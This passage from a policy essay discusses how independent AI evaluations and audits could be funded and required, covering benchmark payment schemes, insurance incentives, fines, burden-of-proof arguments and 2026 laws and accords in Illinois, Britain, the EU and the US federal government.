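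Much of the makers' risk comes from how fast models improve while they work, which they can't control. A data company could absorb a $900,000 loss, but a team of four accountants probably couldn't. Paying part of the price in advance would let smaller teams compete.

The funder could also pay monthly for as long as the benchmark separates leading models. To earn $1.8 million from a benchmark that lasts 14 months, the maker would need about $129,000 a month. Monthly payment rewards durable tasks and gives the maker a strong reason to keep them secret.

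If a funder promises to buy a benchmark that meets a set standard, AI developers have no say over who takes part, provided they don't write the standard. The weakness is that a team that misses the standard still owns 300 carefully written tasks, which a developer may want to buy for training. If those tasks resemble the winning set, selling them could spoil the benchmark the funder has just bought. The funder could buy the losing sets too, but that would remove much of the saving from paying only for the winning one.

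### Audits and insurance that create customers

Illinois will require AI developers to buy annual compliance audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The requirement gives auditors a regular income, but the developer still chooses them and can replace them. The law also gives the state few ways to detect a lenient audit. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

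Compliance audits may also fund few new tasks. If five developers each spent $2 million a year on audits and auditors put a tenth of that into writing tests, the resulting $1 million a year would pay for about one set of 300 tasks. Auditors may find it cheaper to reuse old benchmarks unless the law requires tests that current models haven't saturated.

Under a stricter model, Britain's financial regulator can order a firm to undergo an expert review, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. An AI regulator with this power could hire a biologist when a developer's own evidence looked weak.

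Proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois by requiring audits every six months by federally licensed organisations. One draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect those organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might encourage more organisations to become auditors, but it would also make them less afraid of being sued, a fear that seems to help keep financial auditors honest.

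Fines are a poor substitute for a dedicated fund. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposed Energy Department testing programme with penalties of at least $1 million a day, which it judges high enough to hurt the largest companies. But at $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day, so the minimum fine would be 0.7% of its revenue.

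Insurers could create demand for evaluations by offering discounts for good test results. If a developer could cut a $20 million premium by 10%, it would have reason to spend up to $2 million on testing. The discount is worth little unless courts can make developers pay for the harm their models cause. And if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above that, including those from the worst catastrophes.

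*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It models a narrower kind of insurance, in which the insurer certifies that a provider has kept enough human skill to cope without its AI. If the insurer charges every provider in a class the same rate, competent providers pay extra because weak ones share the class. A more precise audit reduces that extra payment, which is part of the insurer's profit. If premiums instead follow each provider's own record, the audit costs the insurer money without raising its margin. In both cases an insurer acting alone buys no auditing, even though the insurer and provider together would gain from some. Auditing would happen only if they agreed to share the cost or a law required it.

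### Who should have to prove what

Some critics think better funding would expand a bad system. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI companies* argues that evaluation lets developers proceed until someone else proves a particular model is dangerous. Its author thinks developers should have to prove their research is safe before they continue, given how seriously experts take the risk of extinction. The author also objects that charities and taxpayers pay for tests that help companies, which give up almost nothing.

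The objection about money is weaker against a compulsory levy, since developers would pay. The objection about proof is harder to answer, because tests can reveal a danger but can't establish that a model is safe. The British institute says it doesn't aim to call any system "safe". If a developer may release its model whenever the evidence is inconclusive, uncertainty benefits the developer no matter how independent the evaluator is.

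People who replied to the essay argued that a working evaluation industry makes strict laws easier to pass, because legislators can require an existing test instead of inventing one. One pointed to American drug law, which expanded in stages until, in 1962, it required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Shifting the burden of proof in that case took a public disaster as well as earlier regulation. Evaluators who want the same for AI would need a law that forbids release until the developer has produced enough evidence, not just a larger testing budget.

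### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's code of practice requires independent assessment in some cases, but developers choose whether to sign it. The AI Act requires conformity assessments for some high-risk uses, such as lending. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the act and code together as implying a need for independent auditors. The code doesn't set up a fund for these auditors. The AI Office's contracts supply some public money, but only for work it orders.

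Britain has no comparable requirement. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that includes independent checks. Business Quarter (December 2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted such principles to come before a British AI bill. For now, Britain funds evaluation mainly through its AI Security Institute.

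Illinois has the strictest rule of any American state. Its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* distinguishes from a duty to be audited. Connecticut is running a pilot that can approve up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them some reason to pay for a check that the state doesn't require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice had become law.

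The federal government relies on developers' voluntary promises, backed by some pressure. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, so a developer might hesitate to refuse access. The known terms provide access for officials but no funding for outside evaluators.

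In September, six companies signed a separate accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

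Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This should bring evaluators some new business, although each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The companies aim to hold board reviews by the end of January 2027 but have set no deadline for finishing the audits.
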